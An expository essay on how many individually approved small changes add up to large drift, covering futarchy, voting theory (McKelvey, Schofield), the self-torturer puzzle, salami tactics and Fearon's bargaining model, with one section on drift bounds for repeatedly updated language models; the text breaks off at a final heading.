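# Cumulative Drift Through Small Approved Policy Changes

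## Why a limit on each change does not limit the total

Cumulative drift happens when an institution, such as a legislature or a company that keeps updating its software, makes many small changes, approving each one, and ends up far from where it began. The status quo is the set of policies in force just before a proposed change. An approval rule, such as a vote or a statistical test, determines whether the change is adopted. A careful institution may add a step cap, which forbids any single change whose effect exceeds some fixed size. The cap guarantees continuity for one decision but much less over a long series than people tend to assume, because every adopted change becomes part of the status quo from which the institution measures the next one.

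The question matters for proposals to govern by decision markets, whose prices forecast an outcome if someone takes a given decision. Futarchy is the most ambitious of these proposals. Voters and their representatives define a measure of national welfare, and speculators bet on which policies would raise it. Under the basic rule in *Futarchy*, by the economist Robin Hanson, a proposal becomes law when a betting market "clearly estimates" that it would increase expected national welfare. The market sets one price for welfare if the proposal passes and another if it fails, and bets on the condition that does not occur are called off. In a deliberately extreme example on the discussion site LessWrong, welfare contracts trade at 125 if a policy passes and 65 if it does not, so the policy passes. But prices are noisy, and a gap between 125 and 124 might mean nothing. This is the reason for an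 adoption margin, the amount by which the forecast for a change must beat the forecast for the status quo. In Overcoming Bias' *Futarchy Details*, Hanson suggests fitting a statistical model to the two prices and approving a change only when the gap is unlikely to be chance. Working systems use cruder rules. MetaDAO runs such markets for online organisations that hold a common treasury on a blockchain, and Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* describes a proposal there with a pass threshold of 3%. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* gives an example with a 2% hurdle. The sums involved are still modest, with Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* counting $50.5 million under decision markets across 22 organisations in October 2026.

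Hanson's rule has a margin and no step cap. A nervous constitution-writer would probably want one, so suppose there is one.

### Displacement and path length

Displacement is the distance between the present state and the starting state. Path length is the sum of the sizes of all the steps taken, including those that cancel out. A country that raises a tax by one point a year for ten years, and then lowers it by one point a year for ten more, has a path length of 20 points and a displacement of zero. (Majority votes can even carry a series round in a circle, which adds to path length for ever.)

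What connects the two is the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct way. Write x₀ for the starting state, xₙ for the state after n changes, D for distance and d for the step cap. Then:

D(x₀, xₙ) ≤ D(x₀, x₁) + D(x₁, x₂) + … + D(xₙ₋₁, xₙ) ≤ n × d

The net change in policy after n changes is never larger than the sum of the individual changes, which is at most n times the cap. It reaches that maximum when every change is as large as the cap allows and all go in the same direction. The cap therefore limits the total for any given n, but n itself has no limit and can grow quickly. Hanson would auction regular slots for proposals, perhaps one a week or one a day. If a proposal passed every week, there would be 100 changes in under two years.

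How close a series comes to the ceiling depends on how its steps line up. Take d = 1 and n = 100, and let every step be full size, so that path length is 100. Displacement is then 100 if all the steps point the same way, but typically about 10 if each step goes in an independent random direction. This is because squared displacement is the sum of the squared steps plus cross terms between pairs of steps, and with random directions the cross terms average out to zero. The average squared displacement is therefore 100 × 1, whose square root is 10, however many dimensions policy has.

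A slight lean in one direction falls between these cases. If each step is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, the average step is +0.2. After 100 steps, the expected displacement is 20, with a standard deviation of about 10.

| Pattern, every step of size 1 | 25 changes | 100 changes | 400 changes | 2,500 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in one direction | 25 | 100 | 400 | 2,500 |
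| Average bias of 0.2 a step | 5 | 20 | 80 | 500 |
| Independent random directions | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |

After 25 changes, a bias of 0.2 has moved the state no further than chance alone would have, and an observer would struggle to tell the two apart. After 2,500 changes, it has moved the state ten times as far as chance would have. A bias of b overtakes the random scatter after roughly 1/b² changes and stays larger from then on. A bias of 0.02, which nobody would notice in any single decision, therefore overtakes it after about 2,500 changes.

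Many caps are set as percentages, and percentage changes compound when each one is calculated from the latest figure. A programme that loses 2% of its budget each year has 0.98³⁵, or about 49%, of the original budget left after 35 years. Rises of 2% double a quantity after 35 changes and multiply it by more than seven after 100. If the institution calculated each 2% from the original figure, 100 rises would only triple it.

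That last difference comes from the baseline, the state against which the institution measures the size of a change. A moving baseline resets to the new status quo after each adopted change, while a fixed baseline stays the same. The step cap described here uses a moving baseline. A cap of 1 measured from a fixed baseline would hold displacement to 1 permanently, and would also block most reform once the first change or two had used up the room. (Researchers who penalise AI agents for their side effects face much the same choice, step by step or in total.)

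### What the approval rule leaves out

The size of the drift alone is little guide to whether it is bad, since people may welcome a large change. Problems arise when the approval rule considers only measured welfare, W, but people also care about an unmeasured value, V.

Let W be an index of income and health, and let V measure citizens' privacy. Both start at 100. A government proposes a series of links between its databases, first connecting tax records with housing benefit, then housing benefit with school enrolment, and so on. Each link cuts fraud or saves staff time, which raises W by 0.5, but it also lowers V by 1, the most the step cap allows. Every proposal satisfies the rule and passes, so after 100 links W is 150 and V is zero. If V could go below zero, more such links would keep lowering it, and the rule would still allow each one.

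Someone who cared about both privacy and the measured outcome might have gladly accepted the first trade. Losing a point of privacy matters little when there are a hundred and much more when there are five, but the rate of exchange stays the same because the rule does not take V, the privacy that remains, into account. Hanson's remedy would be a better measure. He expects elected representatives to improve on GDP by adding things such as leisure, inequality and the environment. This would leave fewer values unmeasured, but some would remain because a bet has to be settled on something that officials can measure afterward.

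The argument does not need the strong assumption that V falls at every step. In a hypothetical pool of 200 proposals, 100 would raise V by one point and 100 would lower it by one. Adopting 100 of them at random leaves V roughly where it started, give or take seven points. But if W and V conflict mildly, then of the 100 proposals that raise W, perhaps 60 lower V and 40 raise it, with the reverse split among the 100 that lower W. The rule adopts the 100 that raise W, and V falls by 20 points. Because the pool was evenly split on V, this loss comes from selecting on W, and it averages 0.2 points per step, the same as in the table.

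W and V may conflict because they often compete for the same land, money or attention. Conflict may also emerge over time, because reforms that raise both meet little opposition and tend to pass early. Once the institution has used those up, the remaining reforms raise W but lower V, so V may begin a steady decline only after a long, reassuring period.

Raising the adoption margin is a limited remedy. Suppose that a proposal's expected loss in V is a quarter of its gain in W. Then every four points gained in W come with an expected loss of one point in V, whether the gain comes from eight small reforms or two larger ones. A higher margin lets fewer changes through, which slows the loss of V and the gain in W in the same proportion.

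The margin does limit total displacement. If every adopted change raises W by at least m, and W can rise by at most R in total, then at most R/m changes can pass, and displacement cannot exceed d × R/m. With R = 50, m = 0.5 and d = 1, the limit is 100, the same as the displacement in the privacy example. This limit is loose, and it disappears if W can grow indefinitely, as an index built on national income can, or if the gains forecast by the market repeatedly fail to occur.

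### The tyranny of small decisions

In 1966 the Cornell economist Alfred Kahn described a real loss of this kind and called it the "tyranny of small decisions". His example was the passenger train to Ithaca, New York. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) describes the train as slow and uncomfortable, but the only reliable way into town in all weather. People took it only when they could not go by car, bus or plane. It did not earn enough, so the railway closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of commuters.

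Each car trip was too small a choice to affect the survival of the line, and each traveller assumed the train would still be there next time. The railway had one large decision to make, and it made that decision by adding up the small ones. In Kahn's general example, which Futility Closet quotes, a hundred consumers each pick the same small option, and the market responds with one large decision that is the sum of their choices. Those consumers would not necessarily have voted for the large decision if given the chance.

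Ticket revenue corresponds to W here, and the standing availability of a train corresponds to V. A ticket paid for a trip, but nobody sold the assurance of a train in a snowstorm, so the railway's accounts did not record what that assurance was worth. Kahn proposed asking residents how much each would pledge per year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service, and comparing the pledges with what they had actually been spending. He thought the pledges would be higher. His evidence was introspection about his own case, so the example supports the mechanism better than it supports the size of the loss.

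The ecologist William Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, applied the idea to land and water. Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marsh through hundreds of conversions of small tracts, though no one planned the overall loss. Odum supposes that the public would have chosen preservation if asked, but he cites no poll. He argues that upper levels of government should set the rules within which lower levels decide, and that in these cases the upper levels never took up the larger question. He adds that planners and politicians find it far easier to settle a single tract of land than to adopt a policy for a whole region.

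Small changes can do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects, as in Odum's account of the Florida Everglades. Drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells to supply Miami were added one at a time. Together they reduced the flow of surface water into the national park, made droughts worse and led to unnaturally hot fires. One canal through an otherwise intact wetland would presumably have done little of this.

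Suppose that no change does any harm by itself, but every pair of changes does 0.01 units of harm. The first change then adds no harm, the second adds 0.01, and the hundredth, which pairs with 99 earlier changes, adds 0.99. Each change stays under a limit of 1, but the 100 changes form 4,950 pairs, so the total harm is 49.5.

An assessor who studies each of a hundred proposals as though nothing else had changed will find no harm in any of them, while one who measures each proposal from the latest status quo will find the harm it adds, which will be within the cap every time. This could easily happen with the linked databases, since a hospital file without names and an address register with birth dates may both be harmless until someone joins them. The total is therefore sure to stay within n × d only if the institution measures each change on top of the earlier ones.

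### Two formal results on repeated model updates

Two papers from 2026 work out how the steps add up in language models that change repeatedly, where each one is much easier to measure than the effect of a law.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, study a model that repeatedly revises its own answers. Their drift index compares each cycle's output with a fixed baseline, the initial model's output. One of their worries is "gradual misalignment", in which no single cycle violates anything but the system still ends up far from its objectives. Their central assumption is that one cycle can change drift by at most a fixed multiple of the change in answer quality. Adding up the cycles, they conclude that expected drift after C cycles grows at most in proportion to C when quality improves on average, and in proportion to √C when the average change in quality is near zero.

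This has the same form as the arithmetic of biased and random steps. However, the proof is a sketch, and the √C rate does not follow from it as written. The sketch adds up the absolute sizes of the quality changes, which gives a path length that grows in proportion to C even when the ups and downs cancel. The √C rate is correct for net displacement when the signed steps are independent. The proof also assumes that drift occurs only when quality changes, which excludes without argument any cycle that leaves measured quality unchanged but shifts something else.

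The same paper describes conditions under which drift levels off. If each cycle carries over only a fraction L of the drift so far and adds L × μ, where μ is the average improvement in quality, then drift settles at Lμ/(1 − L). With μ = 0.1, drift settles at 0.1 when L is 0.5 and at 0.9 when L is 0.9, but it has no ceiling once L reaches 1. Sahoo and colleagues assume this recurrence rather than derive it. Still, it shows that a ceiling requires something that moves the state back towards the start, which a step cap does not do. In their experiments, on 189 tasks with up to 20 cycles each, the index rose early and on average flattened out by cycles 3 to 5. But each run stopped as soon as its index crossed the alarm threshold, so the experiments offer little evidence about what an unchecked series would do.

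Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, prove a firmer result for a narrower question. Before training an update, the developer declares the region of inputs on which the model's decisions are meant to change. Every changed decision outside that region counts as a leak. The share of traffic that falls outside every declared region and gets different decisions from the first and last models is at most the sum of the individual updates' leaks. This is the triangle inequality again, with disagreement as the distance. If the first and last models disagree on an input, then some two consecutive models must disagree on it, and the chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their chances.

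If each update may leak onto a share e of inputs, the bound on total drift after n updates is n × e. After about 1/e updates, the bound reaches 100% and no longer limits the drift. At a tolerance of 5% this takes 20 updates, so twenty certificates, each of them valid, together guarantee nothing about the distance from the original model. The true drift may still be smaller than the bound, because it equals the sum of the leaks only if the updates leak onto different inputs and no later update reverses an earlier leak.

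Usama and Qadir also put two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, through four successive updates: medical training, legal training, a rule for relabelling news articles and a batch of edited facts. With ordinary training, drift outside the declared regions reached 19.0% in one model and 41.1% in the other. Adding a training term that kept each updated model's decisions close to its predecessor's reduced drift to 4.3% and 5.8%. For these restrained updates, adding up the step-by-step certificates gave guaranteed upper bounds on drift of 12.0% and 17.6%. Comparing the last model directly with the first, as a fixed baseline, gave bounds less than half as large, at 5.2% and 6.8%.

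The declared regions also accumulate. By the fourth update, they covered about 40% of the test traffic, and the guarantee had never applied in those regions.

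## How a chain of sound decisions can end somewhere nobody would choose

Three voters hold 33 units of wealth each. A motion gives two of them 2 units apiece and takes 8 from the third. The two who gain vote for it, and it passes 2 to 1. Later motions have the same form but rotate the loser, so each voter loses once in every three votes. Over a full round, each voter gains 2 twice and loses 8 once, a net loss of 4. After seven rounds, or 21 votes, each voter holds 5.

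Nobody lied, and each time two voters correctly saw that the motion would leave them better off than the latest status quo. All three would have chosen the starting state over the final one, but they never voted between the two. These voters care only about wealth, so their loss does not involve an unmeasured value, as the loss of privacy from linked databases does. It happens because the majority changes from vote to vote, and each majority ignores what the motion costs the loser.

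A cap on the size of each change would only slow the decline. If the winners gain 0.02 and the loser gives up 0.08, every motion still passes, and the same decline takes 2,100 votes.

### McKelvey's theorem

The political scientist Richard McKelvey (1976) showed in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models and Some Implications for Agenda Control* that majority voting has this weakness quite generally. He treated each policy as a point in a space with one dimension for each issue, such as the tax rate or the size of the army. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to it. Suppose that there are at least two dimensions and that every policy would lose a majority vote to some other policy. Then a finite series of proposals, each beating the one before, can lead from any policy to any other, however far apart they are.

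A chairman who knew everyone's preferences and controlled which proposals came up, and in what order, could exploit this to lead the committee to almost any outcome. This assumes that the voters vote sincerely, backing whichever option they prefer in the present vote without regard to what comes next.

The condition about undominated points is easy to meet. With a single issue, the median voter's ideal point beats every other policy, so majority voting settles there. With two issues, a policy is normally unbeaten only if it is one voter's ideal point and the other voters' ideal points pair off in exactly opposite directions from it. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, calls such symmetry extremely unlikely.

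The proof uses median lines, which have no more than half of the ideal points on either side. The chairman reflects the status quo across a median line and proposes a point just short of the reflection. Voters whose ideal points lie on or beyond the line are closer to the new point, and they form a majority if the number of voters is odd. If the median lines do not all cross at one point, some median line always has the status quo and the centre of the electorate on the same side, and reflecting across that line moves policy further from the centre. By repeating this, the chairman can move policy as far out as he likes. Once it is far enough out, he can propose the intended destination, which is closer to the centre and wins in a single vote.

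McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to much more general preferences. He also found that a series of votes can even reach Pareto-dominated points, where some other policy would be better for at least one person and worse for nobody. The three voters with 5 units each are at such a point.

The theorem proves only that a path exists, not that a legislature will follow it. According to earlier work summarised in *Dynamical Convergence in the Euclidean Spatial Model* (Tovey, 1992), sincere majority voting tends to keep policy near the centre if proposals arrive at random. Policy moves far from the centre only if motions come up in an order that takes it there, whether by design or by bad luck.

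### What happens when every step is small

McKelvey's route can involve enormous jumps across the policy space, which a step cap would forbid. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, worked out how much difference the cap makes. They measured disagreement among voters by the size of the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. If the yolk has radius r, no single vote can move policy more than 2r further from the yolk's centre, even without a cap.

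In their example, r is 1 and the cap is 6. A policy 2 units from the centre can move out to 4 in one vote, as it could without the cap. From 10 units it can reach only 10.58, and from 30 only 30.20. These figures follow a simple rule, in which D is the greatest distance from the centre after a vote, d is the distance before it, and m is the cap:

D² = d² + 2rm

Each vote therefore adds at most 2rm to the squared distance. Going from 2 units out to 30 takes at least 75 votes with the cap, compared with at least 14 without it. The triangle inequality alone would allow a displacement of 450 over those 75 votes. Outward drift under majority rule is much slower than that, growing at most with the square root of the number of votes. This limit depends on voters having ideal points and caring only about distance from them. The three voters who want more wealth each lose 4 units per round, and the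 loss does not slow down.

Schofield (1978), in *Instability of Simple Dynamic Games*, studied the limiting case, in which every step is arbitrarily small. He looked for local cycles, series of tiny majority-approved moves that return to their starting point without going far from it. Whether they exist depends on the number of dimensions. Miller explains that in two dimensions, a policy that moves continuously loses its majority when it reaches the median line its supporters were moving it towards. This keeps it more or less inside the Pareto set, the region where no change could please everyone.

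The protection fails in higher dimensions. Schofield (1983), in *Generic Instability of Majority Rule*, found that with an odd number of voters and at least three dimensions, almost all combinations of smooth preferences produce cycles arbitrarily close to every policy. *Structural Instability of the Core* (1986) adds that in four or more dimensions the region of cycles is almost always connected, so tiny approved steps can in principle lead from nearly any policy to nearly any other. With an even number of voters, each threshold is one dimension higher.

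The wealth example has three dimensions, one for each voter's holding. If the total were fixed at 99, the possible divisions would lie in a plane, and majorities could pass wealth around forever without making everyone poorer. Real policy has far more than three dimensions, so a step cap does not rule out large drift by majority vote, although it can make the drift very slow.

### Rules that keep majorities near the centre

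Legislatures look much more stable than these theorems might suggest. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle, 1980) argues that the theorems are profound but less damaging than some scholars feared, because outcomes also depend on the institution where the vote takes place. Committees with separate jurisdictions, or rules that keep amendments to one subject, can force members to vote on one dimension at a time. The median position on each dimension is then stable. If a motion could change only one voter's wealth, the series that ruined the three voters would never start, because nobody would gain from taking 8 units from a colleague if the motion couldn't give them to anyone else.

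Another common rule puts the status quo last in the order of voting, so that whatever survives the amendments must still beat the existing law. This would have saved the three voters if all 21 motions had been amendments to one bill, since the final vote would have been between 5 units each and 33. But the rule fixes the baseline for only one bill. The next bill is compared with the new law, so if a legislature passes one bill a year, the baseline moves every year. Rules can also change, as Fiorina and Shepsle point out, and people who lose under them have a reason to press for that.

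A stricter approval rule also helps. According to Miller, an unbeaten policy must exist if a proposal needs more than m/(m + 1) of the votes to pass, where m is the number of dimensions. That means more than two-thirds for two dimensions and more than three-quarters for three. For ten, it means over 90%, which would make most reform impossible.

Other theorists looked for stability in majority preference itself. One policy covers another if it beats that policy and also beats everything that policy beats. The uncovered set contains the policies that nothing covers, and several kinds of electoral competition and strategic voting produce outcomes in it. It lies within 4r of the centre of the yolk, and Miller's computer studies usually put its edge at 2r to 2.5r. The yolk also tends to shrink as the number of voters grows. With several hundred voters scattered at random, its radius is about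 a quarter of the radius for a small committee, but it can be much larger when voters form two hostile camps.

Miller reports that laboratory voting experiments also produce outcomes in the uncovered set. This is good evidence against the claim that majority voting can lead anywhere. It is weaker evidence about cumulative drift, because a group that reaches one decision in a session has little opportunity to drift as it might over hundreds of decisions.

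Tovey considers voters who support a proposal only if it brings policy closer to their ideal point by more than some margin. This resembles an adoption margin applied to each voter. If the margin exceeds 2r, cycles become impossible and voting must stop after a limited number of changes. With r = 1, a margin of 3 and a start 30 units from the centre, voting stops after at most 29 changes. However, a change of less than 3 units cannot bring anyone more than 3 units closer to their ideal, so a step cap below the margin would block every proposal. An institution that wants this protection therefore has to allow fairly large steps.

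*Stability Induced by "No-Quibbling"* (Feld and Grofman, 1996) considers a minimum step size. If voters ignore any proposal closer to the status quo than some minimum distance, and that distance exceeds 2r, policies near the centre become unbeatable. Tovey shows that cycles are still possible among policies far from the centre, so a series of changes that starts there may never reach the centre.

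### Voters who look ahead

Sincere voting may seem the weakest assumption here, because a voter who is due to lose 8 units tomorrow has a good reason to refuse a gain of 2 today. Feld and colleagues explain that if voters know the full agenda in advance and take the later votes into account, a chairman can move policy at most 4r further from the centre. Such voters would never end up with 5 units each, because any division that beats 33 each must give two people more than 33, and so also beats 5 each. The starting division therefore covers the final one.

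However, a government has no complete agenda to announce, because nobody knows all the later motions. Whatever it adopts today stays in force until a later vote replaces it, which economists call bargaining with an endogenous status quo. Voters who care enough about the future may refuse a change they like if it opens the way to one they dislike, but refusing helps only if it makes the later change less likely.

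If the three voters expect every future motion to pass whatever they do now, each potential winner should take the 2 units, because refusing them would not prevent the later losses. If they instead expect one approval to set off all the others, and the motions to keep failing without it, the potential winners should refuse, because accepting would eventually leave them with 5 units. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, so equally farsighted voters could end up at either 33 or 5.

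Roberts (2005), in *Condorcet Cycles?*, studies a related model in which the current state faces a randomly chosen alternative in a majority vote at each date. Even with three people and three states, he finds a wide range of possibilities, and sometimes no equilibrium exists unless voters can randomise. Voters who look ahead can show restraint, but they also need some reason to expect it from one another.

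### The self-torturer

This can happen without any conflict between people. Quinn (1990), in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, imagined a man who reaches a terrible result through his own choices alone. He wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, although the high ones are excruciating (Philosophy, Etc., *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, 2011). Each week he can compare the settings, then either stay where he is or go up by one. Each increase earns him $10,000, but he can never go back down.

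At every setting he prefers the next one, because it feels the same and he will be richer. After 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, he has $10 million and is in agony, and he would gladly return the money to be back at 0. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes Quinn's remark that "most of us are like him in one way or another", giving examples such as eating one more bite or smoking one more cigarette. The weekly comparison gives the man a fixed baseline, so he always knows how far he has come, but he cannot tell from it which increase to refuse.

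Quinn's solution was to choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and keep to it. The abstract of *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* explains why this conflicts with the usual theory of instrumental rationality. Suppose the man planned to stop at 200. When he gets there, he prefers 201 and could still stop at 201, so under that theory he should not stop at 200. The same argument applies at 201. A defender of the plan can answer that the man has learned nothing new since making it. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) considers three approaches to such cases, one of which is to ask when it is rational to revise an earlier intention.

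Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman offered another answer, based on vagueness, in a paper that Tenenbaum presented in Toronto, according to The Varsity's *What's a Self-Torturer to Do?* (2009). The man wants a comfortable life and more money, and "comfortable" has no exact boundary. His preference for 201 over 200 is a good guide if those are his only options, but it does not settle what to do in a series of a thousand choices. He may reasonably stop anywhere within a broad range, even though he would rather take one more step, but he is irrational if he never stops. This answer fits ordinary life well. Its weakness is that no particular increase is the mistake, so each week the man can truthfully claim that he need not stop yet.

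Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, who replied to Quinn in 1997, reject the idea that the steps do no harm. If setting 1,000 is agony and setting 0 is painless, then the increases must add pain somewhere, even if comparing neighbouring settings directly doesn't reveal it. Suppose, for simplicity, that each increase adds the same amount of pain and that going from 0 to 1,000 is as bad as losing $20 million. Then each step is as bad as losing $20,000 but earns him only $10,000, so the man should refuse the first one.

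If Arntzenius and McCarthy are right, institutions that measure small harms better could identify which changes to reject. But if Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, even perfect assessment of each step may not be enough, and someone has to decide how far the series as a whole may go.

### What a single welfare measure changes

Futarchy replaces shifting majorities with one number, which prevents some cycles. If every change truly raises measured welfare, W, then W is higher after the last change than before the first, so the series cannot return to its starting point. With total wealth as W, the first motion among the three voters would fail because it lowers the total from 99 to 95.

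This holds only while W stays the same function of policy. If circumstances change, a tariff might raise W in one year and its repeal might raise W five years later, so policy could still return to where it started. The definition of W can change too. Elected representatives would have to weigh its many parts against one another by majority decision, and McKelvey's theorem concerns majority decisions in many dimensions. The cycles could therefore reappear in the choice of W, and a policy that raised W under last year's definition might lower it under this year's.

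Even a permanent measure protects only what it includes. Suppose the measure is total wealth, and every motion gives two voters 5 units each and takes 8 from the third, who is always the same person. Total wealth rises by 2 each time, so the motions all pass. After four motions, the total has grown from 99 to 107, but two voters hold 53 units each and the third holds 1.

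## Salami tactics: splitting a large change on purpose

Salami tactics means splitting a large change that people would resist into small ones that they will not. A series of votes like the one that left a single person with 1 unit out of 107 can happen without anyone planning it, but anyone who wants a large change and knows that others will judge each step separately has a reason to split it. A step cap does not prevent this, because someone using salami tactics already plans to take small steps. The cap may even help them, since it forces honest reformers to split their plans too, and a long run of small proposals from one source then no longer looks suspicious.

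### Where the term comes from

In Hungary's election of November 1945, the centre-right Smallholders' Party won about 57% of the vote and the Communists 17%. Within three years the Communists had absorbed or broken every rival party. Their leader explained the method to party trainees in a February 1952 speech, *How we took over Hungary* (Rákosi, 1952). He said the Communists kept demanding that the Smallholders expel their "reactionary" members. In March 1946, after a demonstration by 40,000 workers, the Smallholders gave up 21 of their deputies, and more expulsions followed. "This work we called 'Salami Tactics'," he said. The Communists took over property the same way, first asking only for government control of the banks and later for nationalisation of the largest ones. Industry passed to the state in four or five phases over several years.

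In the version in TIME's *Salami Tactics*, he describes the method as "demanding a little more each day". The one exception was the secret police, which the Communists insisted on controlling completely from the first day. That exception probably mattered a great deal, because whoever runs the police can make it more dangerous to resist each later demand.

Rákosi may not have coined the term. The historian Norman Stone has suggested that it came from Zoltán Pfeiffer, an anti-communist politician whose party the Communists dissolved in 1947. Rákosi may also not have followed a plan. Kenez (2022), in *Before the Uprising*, thinks that Rákosi gave himself too much credit and that the Communists took stronger steps as the Cold War developed and Moscow allowed, encouraged or ordered them to. When parliament refused to lift the immunity of the Smallholder leader Béla Kovács in 1947, the Soviet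 authorities arrested him anyway. Hungary therefore illustrates salami tactics well, but it is weaker evidence of what they can achieve without an occupying army.

### Why a firm commitment fails against small slices

In *The Art of Commitment* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling joked that a child must have invented salami tactics. Told not to go in the water, the child sits on the bank and puts his feet in. He then stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before, and starts to wade. Soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

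The parents' rule fails because "in the water" has no exact boundary. Schelling thought that most commitments are vague in this way, often because nobody could define them in full detail. No government goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. A commitment does not operate below some level of offence, and usually neither side knows exactly what that level is. An intruder can test it with a trespass and call it an accident if he meets resistance. If he meets none, the trespass becomes a precedent, and he repeats it on a larger scale.

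Drawing a sharper line is sometimes impossible, so Schelling suggested building a reputation for occasionally reacting when there is no need to. Suppose each slice has a 5% chance of provoking a full response. One slice is then fairly safe, but 14 slices are slightly more likely than not to provoke one. The tactic can also fail by accident when the side using it doesn't know how much the other will tolerate. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had used this tactic in Cuba for a long time before the missile crisis, apparently without realising that American patience had a limit.

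This advice suits a superpower better than a public authority, because a planning office that randomly refused one in twenty harmless applications would soon lose in court.

### Fearon's model

Schelling's defender is confused or inattentive. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) that slicing can also work against a defender who understands exactly what is happening.

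Two states divide a territory. In each period the attacker announces a new division as a fait accompli, which the defender must either accept or go to war to reverse. War ends the game because the winner takes everything for good, and fighting reduces the defender's payoff by c. The attacker's share is x, and p(x) is its chance of winning a war when it holds that share. The odds in any war depend on the previous period's division, since the attacker has not yet had time to turn its latest gain into soldiers. But if the defender accepts, the attacker starts the next period stronger.

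Both sides value a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now. With δ = 0.9, owning the whole territory forever is worth 1/(1 − δ) = 10.

The attacker does best to demand the largest share that the defender will accept without a fight. If the defender values territory in simple proportion to its size, the new share x₁ solves this equation, where x₀ is the old share:

(1 − p(x₀))/(1 − δ) − c = (1 − x₁) + δ × [(1 − p(x₁))/(1 − δ) − c]

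The left side is what the defender expects from fighting now. The right side is what it expects from conceding, which is one peaceful period with its remaining territory, followed by the option of fighting at worse odds. When the two sides are equal, the defender is just willing to concede. A larger demand would start a war, which wastes resources the attacker would rather take for itself, and a smaller one would get the attacker less than the defender was willing to concede.

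Suppose that p(x) = x²/(x² + (1 − x)²), the attacker starts with a 60% share, and war lowers the defender's payoff by 0.5. The defender's chance of winning is 30.8%, so fighting now is worth 3.08 − 0.5 = 2.58. If the defender lets the attacker's share rise to 60.85%, it gets 0.39 this period and can fight next period for an expected 2.43, which is worth 2.19 today. The total is again 2.58, so the defender concedes. The same equation gives the next demands.

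| After slice | Attacker's share | Size of slice | Attacker's chance in a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.00% | – | 69.2% |
| 1 | 60.85% | 0.85 points | 70.7% |
| 2 | 61.75% | 0.90 points | 72.3% |
| 3 | 62.72% | 0.97 points | 73.9% |

The slices grow because each one weakens the defender more than it reduces the attacker's appetite. After ten slices the attacker holds about 72%, and after fourteen about 81%. Once the attacker's chance of winning a war passes 95%, the defender expects to lose more by fighting than it would gain, so it gives up whatever remains.

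At each step, the defender compares the demand with its present position and correctly finds that fighting would do no better. Its problem is that the attacker cannot bind itself to stop. If the attacker could promise to stop at 60.85%, the defender would have 39.15% for ever, worth 3.92. Without that promise, the whole series is worth only 2.58 to the defender, the same as war at the outset, so the attacker captures everything that the two sides save by avoiding war.

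Fearon also compared this with a dispute over something that does not affect military power. In a simpler case, the chance of winning equals the share held, p(x) = x, and the war cost and discount factor are the same as before. If the odds were fixed, the attacker would take 5 points at once and then stop. When territory brings power, the defender resists much harder and concedes only half a point per period, but the demands never stop. After ten periods the attacker has gained the same 5 points, and from then on the defender has lost more in total than it would have with fixed odds, despite its greater resistance to each demand.

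### When the series stops by itself

The result depends on how strongly a concession shifts the odds. In the 60% example, a small gain in territory brings a larger gain in the chance of winning, so the side that is ahead tends to take over the other. The tipping point is about 45%. Below that, the attacker would make the concessions, until it held only about 5%.

If territory matters less to the outcome of a war, the series approaches a stable division. Suppose that each extra point of territory adds only half a point to the chance of winning, so that p(x) = 0.25 + 0.5x. An attacker that starts with half the territory takes slices of 0.91, 0.83 and 0.75 points, and the slices keep shrinking as its share approaches 60%. At 60%, the defender has a 45% chance of winning a war, so fighting is worth 4.5 − 0.5 = 4.0 to it. Its remaining 40% of the territory is also worth 4.0 if the defender can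 keep it for ever, so any further demand would make war the defender's better choice. The defender has become more willing to fight because its territory has shrunk faster than its strength.

Fearon found much the same pattern under other bargaining procedures, as long as both sides can always choose war and the divisions keep moving in one direction. The half-point slices under p(x) = x are less robust because they depend on one side having the sole right to make demands.

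A series can also stop because the slices can't be cut thinly enough. In the table's example, if territory could change hands only in provinces worth 5 points each, conceding one would leave the defender with an expected 1.92, against 2.58 from fighting, so it would refuse. If war would reduce the attacker's payoff by 1, the attacker would prefer its present 60% to fighting, and the status quo would freeze. If war would reduce it by only 0.5, the attacker would prefer to fight. A sudden jump in military advantage has the same effect as indivisible territory. Fearon gave the Golan Heights as an example of land that a state might fight for because losing even a little of it would change the odds so much.

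This casts doubt on whether a step cap will protect the weaker party, because small steps are what make it rational to give in. Tovey's voters, who ignored small improvements, also needed fairly large steps to be protected, though for a different reason.

The defender in Fearon's model keeps conceding because it keeps getting weaker. Gieczewski (2023), in *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship*, examined pressure on someone who does not weaken, such as an employee whose boss keeps asking for more work without knowing when she would resign. Jean Tirole had shown in 2016 that the boss in this situation should make one demand and never change it. Anyone who would resign over it does so at once, and the boss has no more reason to push the others harder later than at the start.

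Gieczewski added small random shocks to the employee's willingness to stay, which the boss cannot see. A slight increase now makes her quit only if she was already near her limit and also has a bad shock. Halving the increase halves the gain but cuts the risk to about a quarter, so a small enough increase always looks worthwhile. If the employee does not look ahead, the boss keeps escalating until she quits. Slicing can therefore end with her leaving when neither of them wanted that, even though each increase was a sensible gamble when the boss made it.

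### Florida and Crimea

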